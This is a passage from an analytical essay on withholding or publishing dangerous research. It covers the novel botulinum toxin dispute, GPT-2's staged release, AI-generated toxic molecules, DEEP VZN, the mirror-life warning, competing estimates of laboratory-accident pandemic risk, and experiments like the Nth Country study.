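It is unclear who approved this, and the journal's editors relied partly on an endorsement that nobody had given. One of them, David Hooper, told Scientific American that the journal would have been uncomfortable without the opinions of the government agencies involved. The journal's editorial stated that a committee from several branches of government had reviewed and approved the manuscripts. But in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin* (Korch, 2014), a senior federal health official replied that the government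 had not seen the manuscripts, had no authority to approve them and had not recommended withholding the sequence. California's health department had told reporters that it was acting at the request of federal agencies, but later apologised for the error.

The officials did want the bacterium. NPR's *Who's protecting whom from deadly toxin* (2014) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked for it in 2011, to find out whether the national stockpile of antitoxins would work. In September 2012 Michael Kurilla, who directed biodefence research at NIH, wrote to Arnon that he would "simply declare defeat" if the talks produced only more letters. The CDC received the strain in January 2014.

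Academic researchers also failed to get access. Andreas Rummel, a botulinum specialist in Hanover, asked for the sequence and says Arnon told him to search Google for Iran and botulinum toxin. Rummel argued that even part of the sequence would have helped hospitals recognise the toxin in patients. He also suspected that the toxin was a hybrid of known types. Eric Johnson of the University of Wisconsin objected that nobody could evaluate the discovery without the materials.

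CIDRAP's *Biosecurity experts laud withholding of data on new toxin* reported praise for Arnon's decision to withhold the sequence. One of the journal's reviewers agreed that the immediate risk of misuse outweighed the benefit of releasing it, but proposed publishing everything in a year or two, once countermeasures existed. The reviewer wrote that the paper would have little value for medicine or biodefence without the sequence.

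Once the CDC had the strain, it found that the toxin was indeed a hybrid and that the antitoxin in the national stockpile neutralised it. A CDC scientist said in NPR's *Worries about unusual botulinum toxin prove unfounded* (2014) that the part of the toxin the immune system recognises closely resembled a known toxin. Susan Maslanka, who led the CDC study, suggested to CIDRAP that the California team had used an older and perhaps weaker antitoxin. This was a guess, but it would explain the team's incorrect result.

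Paul Keim, a former chair of the biosecurity advisory board, thought parts of the process had worked. The team had recognised the danger, and the journal had published a warning without what its editors considered a recipe. But he thought other laboratories should have received the strain sooner, perhaps before publication, and could have received the sequence under confidentiality agreements. He suggested that a third party might hold such data, or that the secrecy might expire after a fixed time. The California department replied that the situation was unusual for it and that it had proceeded carefully because there was no immediate threat.

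Keeping the sequence out of a public database and keeping the bacterium from the CDC were separate decisions. Withholding the sequence is defensible given what Arnon believed at the time. Delaying the CDC's access to the bacterium is much harder to defend, and would be even harder if he had been right about the toxin, because the government would have lost more than two years in which to develop a new antitoxin.

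### GPT-2, 2019

In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of plausible English. It published a paper describing the model and released a small version, but decided on its own to withhold the full one because people might use it to mass-produce fake news, spam or impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

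Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity and of keeping academics from checking its claims. Its defenders thought that AI researchers needed to practice restraint before a truly dangerous model arrived, and that delaying the release gave others time to study how to detect machine-written text.

In August, two graduate students released a model similar in size to the one OpenAI was withholding, which they said they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. By then, OpenAI's withholding protected very little. But the students had needed six months, so the initial delay had some effect. Releasing the model in stages also let OpenAI reconsider at each stage, which it couldn't have done after publishing everything.

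The lack of strong evidence of misuse is harder to interpret, because machine-written spam isn't labelled as such and OpenAI could easily have missed some. GPT-2 also wrote poorly by later standards, so a full release in February might have done little harm. The case is better evidence that staged release is feasible than that GPT-2 needed it. AI companies have since restricted far more capable systems, several of them in 2026.

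### AI-generated toxic molecules, 2022

OpenAI published its method but withheld the model. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, whose drug-design software produced 40,000 candidate toxic molecules, reported that this was possible but withheld much of the method. A skilled chemist who wanted to do the same already had a good start, because the company had built on ideas and data that others could obtain.

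Supporters of the paper can argue that it took a demonstration to get people's attention. Drug designers could have worked out in principle that a program for avoiding toxicity also contains information about toxicity, but few seem to have worried about it until someone published a number. Critics reply that this attention was also the main hazard.

The company could have raised the same concern with the conference's experts, the makers of similar software and government agencies without running the program, but it would probably have persuaded fewer of them. It is unknown how much more persuasive the 40,000 molecules made its case, or whether any attacker noticed.

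### DEEP VZN, ended in 2023

DEEP VZN was a programme to find viruses in wild animals before they infected people. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) announced it in October 2021 with a budget of $125 million over five years, and Washington State University led it. The researchers planned to collect more than 800,000 samples, mostly from wildlife. An earlier programme, PREDICT, had identified about 1,200 new viruses.

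Critics feared that a worker might catch a virus in the field or in a laboratory. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raised a different objection in his testimony to Congress, *Pandemic virus prediction and the proliferation of accessible weapons of mass destruction* (2021). He argued that any virus capable of causing another pandemic is an accessible weapon of mass destruction, and that identifying such viruses would be dangerous however good the researchers' intentions.

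The planners responded to the concern about accidents. Documents obtained by a campaign group, and described in U.S. Right to Know's *Could our nation's newest virus-hunting program cause the next pandemic?*, state that researchers could do more than 80 per cent of the work of characterising new viruses without isolating them. Avoiding live virus makes an accident less likely but doesn't address Esvelt's objection, because a list of the most dangerous viruses would be useful to an attacker even if nobody handled live virus to compile it.

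In December 2021 two White House biosecurity officials privately advised USAID to close the programme, according to BMJ Group. Senator Jim Risch, the senior Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, argued that a development agency lacked the controls to run it safely. USAID began a review, and in July 2023 it told Senate staff that the programme was ending. It later cited "the relative risks and impact of our programming" but published no assessment of either. By then the researchers had spent about $7.6 million, and Fronteras Desk's *USAID virus monitoring program gets canceled* reports that they had not received permission to begin fieldwork.

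Tom Kawula, who helped lead the project, told Donovan Smith that it could have done a lot of good but "got tangled up in some politics" (*Biden administration quashes virus research after critics raise safety concerns*, 2023). He and a colleague acknowledged the risks but said the project would have helped researchers in Africa, Asia and Latin America do surveillance as safely as possible. Some of that surveillance will continue without American training or money, so ending the project may have removed some risks and made others worse.

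In May 2023 congressional critics had asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, to examine this kind of research. GAO's *Virus Field Research* (2024), published nine months after the decision to stop, found that the research had benefits in responding to outbreaks and some ability to predict them, but that it was difficult to show with certainty that it had prevented any. This gives some support to both sides, since it is hard to defend a programme against a risk of catastrophe when nobody can demonstrate its main promised benefit, but prevention is always hard to demonstrate.

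USAID's decision at least followed a review. In June 2025 NIH halted a similar network of ten research centres. SafetyNews quotes a stop-work order that called the research "unsafe for Americans" but did not explain what the danger was.

### The mirror-life warning, 2024 to 2026

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror organisms, microbes built from mirror-image molecules, and published a 299-page technical report. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several of them had once had the long-term goal of making such an organism but changed their minds after analysing the danger. The scientists estimated that creating one was "at least a decade away" and would require large investments.

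The scientists worry that a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants without provoking an effective defence, because immune systems recognise molecules partly by shape. Many of the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not recognise it either. The scientists did not ask for an end to all mirror-image chemistry. Single mirror molecules can't reproduce, and they might make long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

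The case for a public warning about mirror life seems strong for this threat at that time. An attacker couldn't use the idea for years and would need a great deal of money and skill. The people most likely to make a mirror cell were well-meaning scientists, who might stop if someone gave them a good reason, and funders couldn't refuse such projects on safety grounds unless they knew about the danger. Publishing still carried risks, because a detailed report on a possible catastrophe is both an idea hazard and an attention hazard, and most people had never heard of mirror life. The case for publishing would be much weaker if a small group could build the organism within a year.

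The warning also had credible authors, because scientists who give up their own research goal are harder to dismiss than outsiders who ask others to stop. Weart thinks the French physicists might have taken Szilard's plan more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them.

Nobody has observed a mirror organism, so some doubt remains about the danger. It would find fewer nutrients it could use. kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news summary, reports that, according to British government advisers, mirrored molecules might help a bacterium evade immunity but might also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells. These uncertainties are reasons to doubt that a mirror bacterium would destroy life on Earth, but they do little to justify building one to find out.

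In 2025 John Glass, a synthetic biologist, told *Nature* that "pretty much everyone agrees" creating mirror life is a very bad idea. But Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that preventing it is proving harder than expected. Useful research on mirror molecules could also bring a mirror cell closer, so a ban on creating the organism would not settle how close to making one scientists may go. Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, describes scientists pressing for a ban or at least heavy restrictions.

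The Russian summary also reports a warning from the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers in 2026, a RAND strategy in July to prevent anyone from making a mirror organism, and an international conference in Singapore on 28 September. The American funding policy of July 2026 also mentions the creation of mirror organisms. In under two years, the warning had reached governments, though its supporters were still asking for global rules. No mirror organism existed, but the scientists had estimated that none would exist by then even without the warning.

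### What case histories can and cannot show

The botulinum papers are enough to prove that secrecy can keep a mistaken claim from being corrected, but they don't show how often this happens. Eight well-known disputes can't be used to estimate the rate, because people remember them for being unusual.

These decisions look easier in hindsight than they were. The later finding that the stockpiled antitoxin worked does not prove that Arnon was foolish to worry, and the German error about carbon does not prove that Szilard foresaw it. It is fairer to judge people by whether they used the information they had and arranged for someone to check it. This standard applies even when nobody knows how the alternative would have turned out.

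We usually don't know what would have happened if a decision to publish, withhold or stop research had gone the other way. The absence of reported harm from the H5N1 papers doesn't prove that publishing them was safe, though people sometimes cite such a record as proof. If publication had created a 1 per cent chance of misuse each year, the chance of fourteen years without misuse would still be about 87 per cent. It is also impossible to count the pandemics that DEEP VZN might have prevented or caused.

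The cases that reach the public are also a biased sample. Historians know about the withheld fission papers because the war ended, the participants talked and their letters survived. Successful secrecy usually leaves less of a record than secrecy that fails or causes a quarrel, so published cases probably make secrecy look less effective than it is. There is a bias in the other direction too, because a weapons programme that learned something from an open journal would have good reason to hide it.

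## Estimates of the risk that the research itself causes

There is no agreed case of a pandemic that began with a modified virus in a laboratory, so analysts cannot estimate the risk by counting past cases. Instead, they multiply the chance that a laboratory infects somebody in a given year by the chance that the infection then spreads out of control and by the number of people who would die if it did.

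### The basic calculation

Shortly after the US government paused funding in 2014, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated the risk of an accidental pandemic from bird flu viruses altered to spread between mammals. American laboratories that handled the most tightly regulated pathogens had reported four infections at biosafety level 3, the second highest level of containment, over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2 per cent per laboratory per year. A simulation put the chance that an infected worker would start an uncontrolled spread at 10 to 20 per cent, and simpler models gave 5 to 60 per cent. Multiplying 0.2 per cent by the wider range gives a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of starting a pandemic per laboratory-year.

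Past influenza pandemics infected 24 to 38 per cent of the world's population. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that a new strain might kill 1 to 60 per cent of those infected. The upper figure is the death rate among people with confirmed H5N1. They calculated an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year, although nobody would die in the great majority of years.

The article's low estimate of deaths in a pandemic seems to be a slip. It gives a range of 2 million to 1.4 billion, but if 24 per cent of 7 billion people caught the virus and 1 per cent of them died, there would be about 17 million deaths. Only 17 million is consistent with the 2,000 expected deaths. The slip doesn't affect the argument, but Selgelid quotes a later summary that repeats both the 2 million and the 2,000.

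The uncertainty about the accident rate matters more. By the usual statistical standard, four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years are compatible with a true rate of 0.05 to 0.5 per cent a year. Lipsitch and Inglesby also used records from a federal institute's laboratories, which had three infections in 634,500 hours of BSL3 work, or about 1 per cent per full-time worker per year. At that rate, a laboratory with five full-time workers would have about a 5 per cent chance of an infection each year, roughly 25 times the rate in the first set of data.

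Lipsitch and Inglesby called their calculation illustrative and listed reasons why it might be too high or too low. It could be too high because most such experiments take place in laboratories with more protection than standard BSL3, and because a virus that spreads between animals may not spread between people. It could be too low because the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at other safety levels, which makes the BSL3 infection rate look lower than it was, and because some countries have weaker standards than the United States.

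### Fouchier's much lower estimate

Ron Fouchier, whose H5N1 experiments had started the dispute, replied in January 2015 with *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He began with the same American reports and concluded that an infection in his Rotterdam laboratory that spread to anyone else would happen far less often than once every 33 billion years. *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2015) disputed nearly every step. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 40 million, the product of the reductions below.

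| Fouchier's adjustment | Divides the risk by about | Lipsitch and Inglesby's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only viral infections, per person with access, for a staff of ten | 14 | The data are too sparse, and people with access may spend little time in the laboratory |
| Airtight cabinets, training and work in pairs | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccinated staff | 3 | The accident rate already includes many vaccinated workers |
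| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | Somebody has to notice the exposure |
| Infected staff give off less virus | 100 | 5 to 8 is more realistic, even if all goes well |
| Quarantine of exposed staff | 100 | The number is arbitrary, and somebody has to notice the exposure |
| The virus spreads less well than a pandemic strain | 2 | Researchers used ferrets because they were supposed to predict spread in people |

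Fouchier's first adjustment relies on the fact that none of the reported infections involved a virus. But when an event hasn't happened in a given number of laboratory-years, its true rate could plausibly be as high as three divided by that number. Here that upper limit is about 0.15 per cent per laboratory-year, hardly lower than the 0.2 per cent that Lipsitch and Inglesby started from.

Fouchier acknowledges that the tenfold reduction for better containment is an assumption. He had no measurements of how well the individual precautions work. Lipsitch and Inglesby had none either, but they agree that a risk assessment should give some credit for the precautions. Applying only the tenfold reduction, and none of the others, gives a risk of 0.001 to 0.01 per cent per laboratory-year, still millions of times Fouchier's result.

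The weakest part of his calculation is that it multiplies the effects of the safeguards as though they were independent. Antiviral drugs and quarantine, which together are supposed to reduce the risk 500-fold, both depend on somebody noticing the exposure. If staff missed one exposure in ten, the combined reduction would be only about tenfold, because the missed exposures would account for nearly all the remaining risk. The true share may be higher, since Lipsitch and Inglesby quote a review which found that investigators couldn't identify a direct cause for most laboratory infections.

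Some accidents also happen outside the laboratory that has the safeguards. In three incidents the CDC disclosed in 2014, staff sent out material they wrongly believed was harmless or uncontaminated. The sender's airtight cabinets don't protect recipients who open a tube without knowing what is in it.

The two sides disagree partly about which laboratory to consider. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated the risk for a typical BSL3 laboratory. Fouchier estimated it for his own, and he thought only laboratories with comparable precautions should do the work. An average may well overstate the danger in Fouchier's Rotterdam laboratory, but his figure is little help in estimating the risk if many other groups took up the same experiments. Both sides had a stake in the answer, since Fouchier did this research and Lipsitch had campaigned against it.

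### What the accident records contain

Both estimates draw on a small part of the American record of laboratory incidents. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, the simulation that Lipsitch and Inglesby used, notes that the CDC received 639 reports of possible releases between 2004 and 2010. Eleven involved infections, across all safety levels, and none of these killed anyone or spread to another person. These figures are reassuring, but eleven infections without onward spread can't rule out a 5 or 10 per cent chance of spread per infection, and most of the pathogens were not contagious influenza viruses.

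*Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a more recent review, which found 309 infections and escapes involving 51 pathogens from 2000 to 2021. Procedural errors accounted for 69 per cent of them, and eight were fatal. The escapes of the SARS virus are the most relevant to pandemic risk, because that virus had already spread around the world. After the 2003 epidemic, it infected workers in Singapore, Taiwan and China. These count as six escapes or three, depending on how one treats four cases from a single Chinese laboratory, so even well-documented accidents don't yield an obvious number to put into a formula.

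*Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* cites more than 50 documented accidental exposures to high-consequence pathogens between 1975 and 2016, including a smallpox outbreak linked to a laboratory at the University of Birmingham. The count comes from *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, which notes that no such list is complete, partly because the original accounts rely on self-reporting.

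Canada has better data because it has made reporting compulsory. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2022* (Abalos, Gauthier and colleagues, 2023) counted 40 exposure incidents, or 3.8 for every 100 licences, and two suspected infections. The rate of suspected infections was about 0.2 per 100 licences, the same as the American rate. But the two rates are hard to compare, because a licence isn't the same as a laboratory and many licensed laboratories handle ordinary microbes. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine incidents that caused infections, six of which involved salmonella or E. coli. Most of the people infected were highly educated and had years of experience.

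Under-reporting biases almost all these figures downwards. Many high-containment laboratories don't routinely test their staff for signs of past infection, so a mild illness can be mistaken for a cold. Lipsitch and Inglesby note that a review had singled out the Netherlands, where Fouchier works, for poor surveillance of laboratory infections. Institutions also have reasons not to report infections, since they fear bad publicity and one that reports conscientiously may look more dangerous than one that doesn't. Estimates of pandemic risk may be less biased, though, because an outbreak of a new and deadly influenza would be much harder to miss than a single infection.

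### The Gryphon assessment

The US National Institutes of Health commissioned a more thorough analysis from the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to inform the government's biosecurity advisory board (NSABB, 2016). The firm drew up a fault tree, a diagram of the sequences of failures that could let a virus out, with a probability for each failure. It then modelled whether a first infection would start a local outbreak, whether the outbreak would escape control, and how many people a global epidemic would harm.

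*Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande 2016) gives the chance of an infection relative to work with seasonal influenza at the lower biosafety level 2 (BSL2), which it sets at 1. The relative chance was 0.10 for pandemic influenza strains at BSL3, 0.03 for the SARS virus and 0.01 for the MERS virus. Avian influenza scored 0.43, but most of those infections would be in wild birds. Only a small minority of accidents with even the most contagious influenza viruses would start a local outbreak, and only a minority of those outbreaks would become pandemics.

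Gryphon also estimated that an influenza virus that spread like a pandemic strain and killed at least 5 per cent of the people it infected would pose more risk of a global pandemic than any natural strain yet identified. Every other combination of traits it studied would pose less total risk than the natural 1918 virus. For bird flu, the only change that increased the risk was better transmission between people. These results support Lipsitch and Inglesby's decision to concentrate on experiments that increase transmission, and suggest that a policy on every "gain of function" would include a lot of work that adds little danger.

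Gryphon found it impossible to use greater spread among caged ferrets to estimate how fast a virus would spread in human cities. That finding supports neither the assumption that a ferret-adapted virus would behave like a pandemic strain nor Fouchier's assumption that it would be about half as transmissible.

The firm estimated the risk of misuse more roughly. If someone covertly infects a member of the public, the infection is much more likely to spread than if a laboratory worker catches it, because colleagues can monitor and isolate the worker. Deliberate acts would therefore match the risk from accidents even if someone stole a virus or contaminated equipment and infected the public only once every 50 to 200 years. Casagrande thought past thefts and attacks made this rate plausible enough for security to deserve as much attention as safety.

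NIH had also asked for the absolute risk, which Gryphon couldn't provide. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, explain that human error dominates the risk but hardly anyone has measured it. For example, they estimated that a person was about thirty times more likely to respond wrongly to an exhaust fan alarm than the fan was to fail. They found only one source of error rates from biological laboratories, a study of bite injuries among veterinary technicians in Minnesota. For the rest, they borrowed figures from industries such as aerospace and nuclear power.

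*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* attributes to Gryphon an estimate that accidents in American research of this kind have a 0.002 to 0.1 per cent chance of causing a pandemic each year. The paper doubles this range to include misuse, then multiplies it by four because it assumes that a quarter of the research is American, which gives 0.016 to 0.8 per cent a year worldwide. The original range may come from a few pages in Gryphon's final report on "supporting an estimate of absolute risk". But the report's authors say they could give only a relative measure, so the range shouldn't be cited as their finding.

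Outside experts had little time to check any of this before the advisory board met. Klotz (2015) noted in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific’s Report* that critics had less than a month to comment on a thousand pages, and he limited his own comments to one chapter.

### Many laboratories over many years

A risk that seems negligible for one laboratory in one year can become substantial across a field. If each laboratory-year has a probability p of causing a pandemic, the chance of at least one pandemic in n laboratory-years is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For ten laboratories working for ten years, or 100 laboratory-years, that chance is about 9.5 per cent at Lipsitch and Inglesby's upper figure of 0.1 per cent for p, and about 1 per cent at their lower figure of 0.01 per cent. The example is realistic in scale, since in 2017 there were 14 laboratories working on bird flu viruses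 modified to spread through the air between mammals.

At Fouchier's rate, the chance of a pandemic over the same 100 laboratory-years is about three in a billion. A funder who accepted that figure would have no reason to worry about accidents. Under Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimates, the funder would have to ask whether the research was worth a 1 per cent, or even a 9.5 per cent, chance of a pandemic.

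### When the calculation itself may be wrong

There is a general reason to distrust very small estimates. A calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only if the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. The probability that matters is then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

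Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the report's argument is wrong and, if it is, one chance in a thousand of catastrophe. The possibility of a mistake then contributes a risk of one in a million. This is nearly all of the total risk, which is about a thousand times the report's figure.

One in a thousand is a reasonable estimate of how often scientific arguments fail. Journals retract only about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. The flaw might be in the background theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in the arithmetic. The theory was at fault when Lord Kelvin estimated that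 the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew about heat from radioactivity. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

Doubt about an argument could in principle lower an estimate as well as raise it, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall, so in practice the correction raises it. An estimate of 10 per cent would barely move. The formula therefore has little effect on Lipsitch and Inglesby's range but changes Fouchier's estimate drastically. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that Fouchier's argument is badly wrong, and that in that case the risk over 100 laboratory-years is 1 per cent, from Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower figure. The total risk is then 0.1 per cent, to which his own estimate of three in a billion adds almost nothing.

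An independent argument for Fouchier's conclusion would strengthen it much more than elaborating his calculation would, because both arguments would have to fail before the conclusion lost its support. Ord and colleagues also recommend independent replication, and a "red" team that tries to show the danger while a "blue" team tries to assess it objectively.

They admit that the correction also applies to their own paper. But even if their method had only a 10 per cent chance of being right, a report's risk estimate of one in a billion would still rise to about one in ten million.

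### Igniting the atmosphere, and the particle colliders

In 1942 scientists planning the atomic bomb asked whether its heat could start a runaway fusion reaction in the nitrogen of the air and burn off the atmosphere. Hans Bethe calculated that it almost certainly couldn't, because the hot gas would lose energy faster than fusion supplied it. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the argument in a Los Alamos report of 1946, a year after the first test. They agreed that a chain reaction was very unlikely, but they wrote that the argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental foundations, and they wanted further work.

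The conclusion was correct, but eight years later the same laboratory made a serious error in a different fusion calculation. The Castle Bravo bomb of 1954 exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because the designers had left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Fallout reached inhabited islands and killed a Japanese fisherman. First-rate physicists who knew the stakes had overlooked an important reaction, and a similar mistake about the atmosphere would have left no chance to correct it.

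Critics of particle colliders feared that collisions might create a black hole or "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert the Earth into more of the same. An influential paper behind the safety report for the collider at Brookhaven, in New York, put the strangelet risk below two in a billion per year of operation. It relied on the fact that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying the stars. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the paper's argument. If each had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of being flawed, far more than the risk it calculated.

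The report's safety argument had a gap, which Tegmark and Bostrom noticed in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be around to observe the alternative. They corrected for this and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year, so the collider was no more dangerous than the report had said.

The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva was better designed, because each of its three arguments covers some of the cases in which the others fail. The first was that any black holes would evaporate. The second was that even if they didn't, they couldn't lose their electric charge in the way the dangerous scenario required. The third was that, even if both of those arguments failed, the survival of very dense stars showed that black holes would grow too slowly to matter. The analysis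 gave no probability, although *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of its authors spoke of less than 10^−40 at a conference. Nobody can be nearly that confident that reasoning about untested physics is sound.

Ord and colleagues thought even this analysis insufficient. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and the safety argument had one chance in 10,000 of being wrong, the chance of disaster given a wrong argument would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They saw no basis for assuming it was that low. Their standard seems too demanding, because a flawed proof that a bridge will hold doesn't make the bridge likely to fall, and physicists had no positive evidence that dangerous black holes were possible. But the chance of disaster given a wrong argument depends on what one believed before reading the argument,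 and reasonable people may differ by many orders of magnitude about a disaster nobody has observed.

Biologists are better placed to estimate the risk from their research because they can use the rate at which other laboratories have infected people if a laboratory's own safety case turns out to be wrong.

### How the benefits were estimated

No one has produced a comparable calculation for the benefits. Gryphon's staff collected every argument they could find for and against the research, asked the people who had made those arguments to explain them, and compared the experiments with alternatives. They concluded, for example, that changing which animals a coronavirus can infect was critical for developing animal models of human disease, but that alternative approaches could also inform new vaccines and treatments. These judgements are useful, but they are qualitative and cannot be compared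 numerically with an estimated number of deaths.

Lipsitch and Inglesby argue that experiments that create dangerous viruses should be compared with whatever else the money would buy. The experiments may have benefits that nobody can foresee, but so may the vaccine research or surveillance that loses the funding. They also doubt that the experiments improve surveillance. No one has ever identified a pandemic influenza strain in advance, and the 2009 pandemic strain lacked a mutation that experts treated as a warning sign. CDC researchers say that they did use findings from the ferret experiments, including to decide when to send teams to Cambodia, but this doesn't show that the findings improved their decisions.

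Doubts about whether results in ferrets apply to people lower the estimates of both risk and benefit, but Lipsitch and Inglesby think they lower the benefit more. They suppose, purely for illustration, that one in four ferret-adapted strains is dangerous to people and the other three are weakened. The estimated risk then falls to a quarter of its original value, which is still large, but officials who relied on the mutations to identify threats would focus on the wrong virus three times out of four.

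Fouchier also calls the laboratory risk orders of magnitude smaller than the risk of a natural influenza pandemic. Natural pandemics have occurred about every 30 years, which is about a 3.3 per cent chance each year. But the laboratory risk adds to the natural one, so the research has to prevent more harm from natural pandemics than it causes. If ten laboratories each carried a 0.1 per cent annual risk, and a laboratory pandemic were as bad as a natural one, their work would have to prevent about 30 per cent of the expected harm from natural influenza pandemics to break even. At 0.01 per cent it would have to prevent about 3 per cent, and at Fouchier's rate almost any benefit would be enough. It is very hard to believe that this one line of research could achieve a 30 per cent reduction, and though 3 per cent is possible, nobody has shown it.

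### Whether such figures should guide policy

A funder has to approve or refuse the grant even though estimates of the risk differ by a factor of 40 million. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which discusses the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, observes that probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and contested, and that people have to work with them whenever doing nothing is one of the options. A committee that approves the experiment without estimating the risk has acted as if the risk were small enough.

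The estimates are most useful for finding out which factors a decision depends on. For example, whether exposures go unnoticed matters far more than the quality of the fans. Gryphon's comparisons between experiments are more reliable than any absolute figure, because an error in the assumed accident rate affects both sides of a comparison. A funder can use them to identify the few projects that need the most scrutiny without settling how much risk is acceptable.

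A fixed numerical limit for approving individual projects would be much riskier. Applicants know their own laboratories best, so they would probably supply most of the inputs, and Fouchier's letter shows how easily a few favourable assumptions can turn a worrying estimate into a negligible one. If regulators adopt such a limit, someone without a stake in the project should do the calculation, and a result far below the plausible chance of a mistake in that calculation shouldn't count further in the project's favour.

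Better accident data would narrow the disagreement more cheaply than better modelling. After an airliner crashed near Washington in 1974 and killed 92 people, investigators learned that another airline's crew had nearly made the same mistake weeks before, and that the rest of the industry hadn't been warned. Aviation authorities then created a no-fault system for reporting errors and near misses. Ritterson and Casagrande wanted the same for laboratories, along with about $5 million a year for biosafety research, roughly a thousandth of the budget of the main federal institute for infectious disease. The reporting rules that NIH proposed in August 2026 would supply some of the missing data if laboratories complied.

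## Experiments on how much knowledge helps an attacker

Very few people have tried to cause mass harm with published research, so there is no record of misuse like the one for laboratory infections, which happen often enough to be counted. Some researchers have instead asked people to attempt part of what an attacker would have to do, and observed how far they got.

### The Nth Country Experiment

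By early 1964 four countries had tested nuclear weapons, and American officials wondered how hard it would be for the next one, the "Nth country", to develop them. That May the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons, began an experiment to find out. Frank (1967), in *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment*, describes the aim as seeing whether a few capable physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons could produce a credible design from unclassified sources.

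Two young physicists, Dobson and Pipkorn, started part-time, and a third, Selden, joined in March 1965. They couldn't discuss their ideas with the weapon designers who worked around them. They requested any measurements or calculations they needed in writing, and a committee of senior staff acted as the imaginary country's technical support. The laboratory had planned for one year, but the experiment took almost three and required about three person-years of work. In late 1965 the physicists thought they could finish in "a month or two", but they spent another year on the design.

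They believed their final design was credible without a test. Later accounts generally say the laboratory's experts agreed, but this is hard to confirm because censors removed the main conclusions from the summary before its release. Joseph Durso requested the full physics report, a separate document, under freedom of information law in 2019, and the online record of his request shows no response.

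The experiment suggests that by the mid-1960s, keeping the design secret was a weak defence against a country with a few good physicists. It provides much less evidence about whether such a country could get a bomb, because the team didn't have to build the device or produce any fissile material, which Frank lists as a separate major problem. The team also knew from the start that a bomb was possible and had twenty years of published physics to draw on, advantages that the wartime designers at Los Alamos lacked.

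Other conditions slowed them down. They worked part-time, and at first they put off asking for help because they didn't want to look foolish. The experiment had one team and no comparison group, so nobody can say how much faster they would have been with access to secret documents. The three physicists also wrote material that the government still withholds, even though the only classified information they had seen was in papers produced in the experiment.

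### Copying a threat in order to study it

The Livermore physicists produced only a design. In September 2001 the New York Times disclosed three secret American biodefence projects in which agencies had made something or planned to. In Project Clear Vision, the Central Intelligence Agency had built and tested copies of a Soviet bomblet for spreading germs, without live pathogens. In Project Bacchus, a Pentagon agency had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from commercial equipment and used it to make harmless bacteria, to learn whether terrorists could do the same unnoticed. In Project Jefferson, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to recreate a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists said could overcome a vaccine.

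Bacchus tested what an attacker could do, using a harmless product in place of a dangerous one. Clear Vision and Jefferson were threat characterisation projects, and Clear Vision in particular raised the question of whether the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 allows a country to copy a weapon for defensive study.

The convention's first article prohibits biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no protective or other peaceful justification, so a small amount of resistant anthrax for testing a vaccine is arguably legal. The article also prohibits weapons and delivery equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict", with no exception for defence.

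American officials argued that the projects complied with the treaty because they were defensive, and that a bomblet built to study a threat isn't designed for hostile purposes. Critics replied that the Soviet designers had intended it for hostile purposes, and that copying a design doesn't change what it is for. Officials in the Clinton administration had disagreed about this among themselves. I think most readers would say the critics have the better reading of the text, because the treaty includes a protective exception in one part but not in the other.

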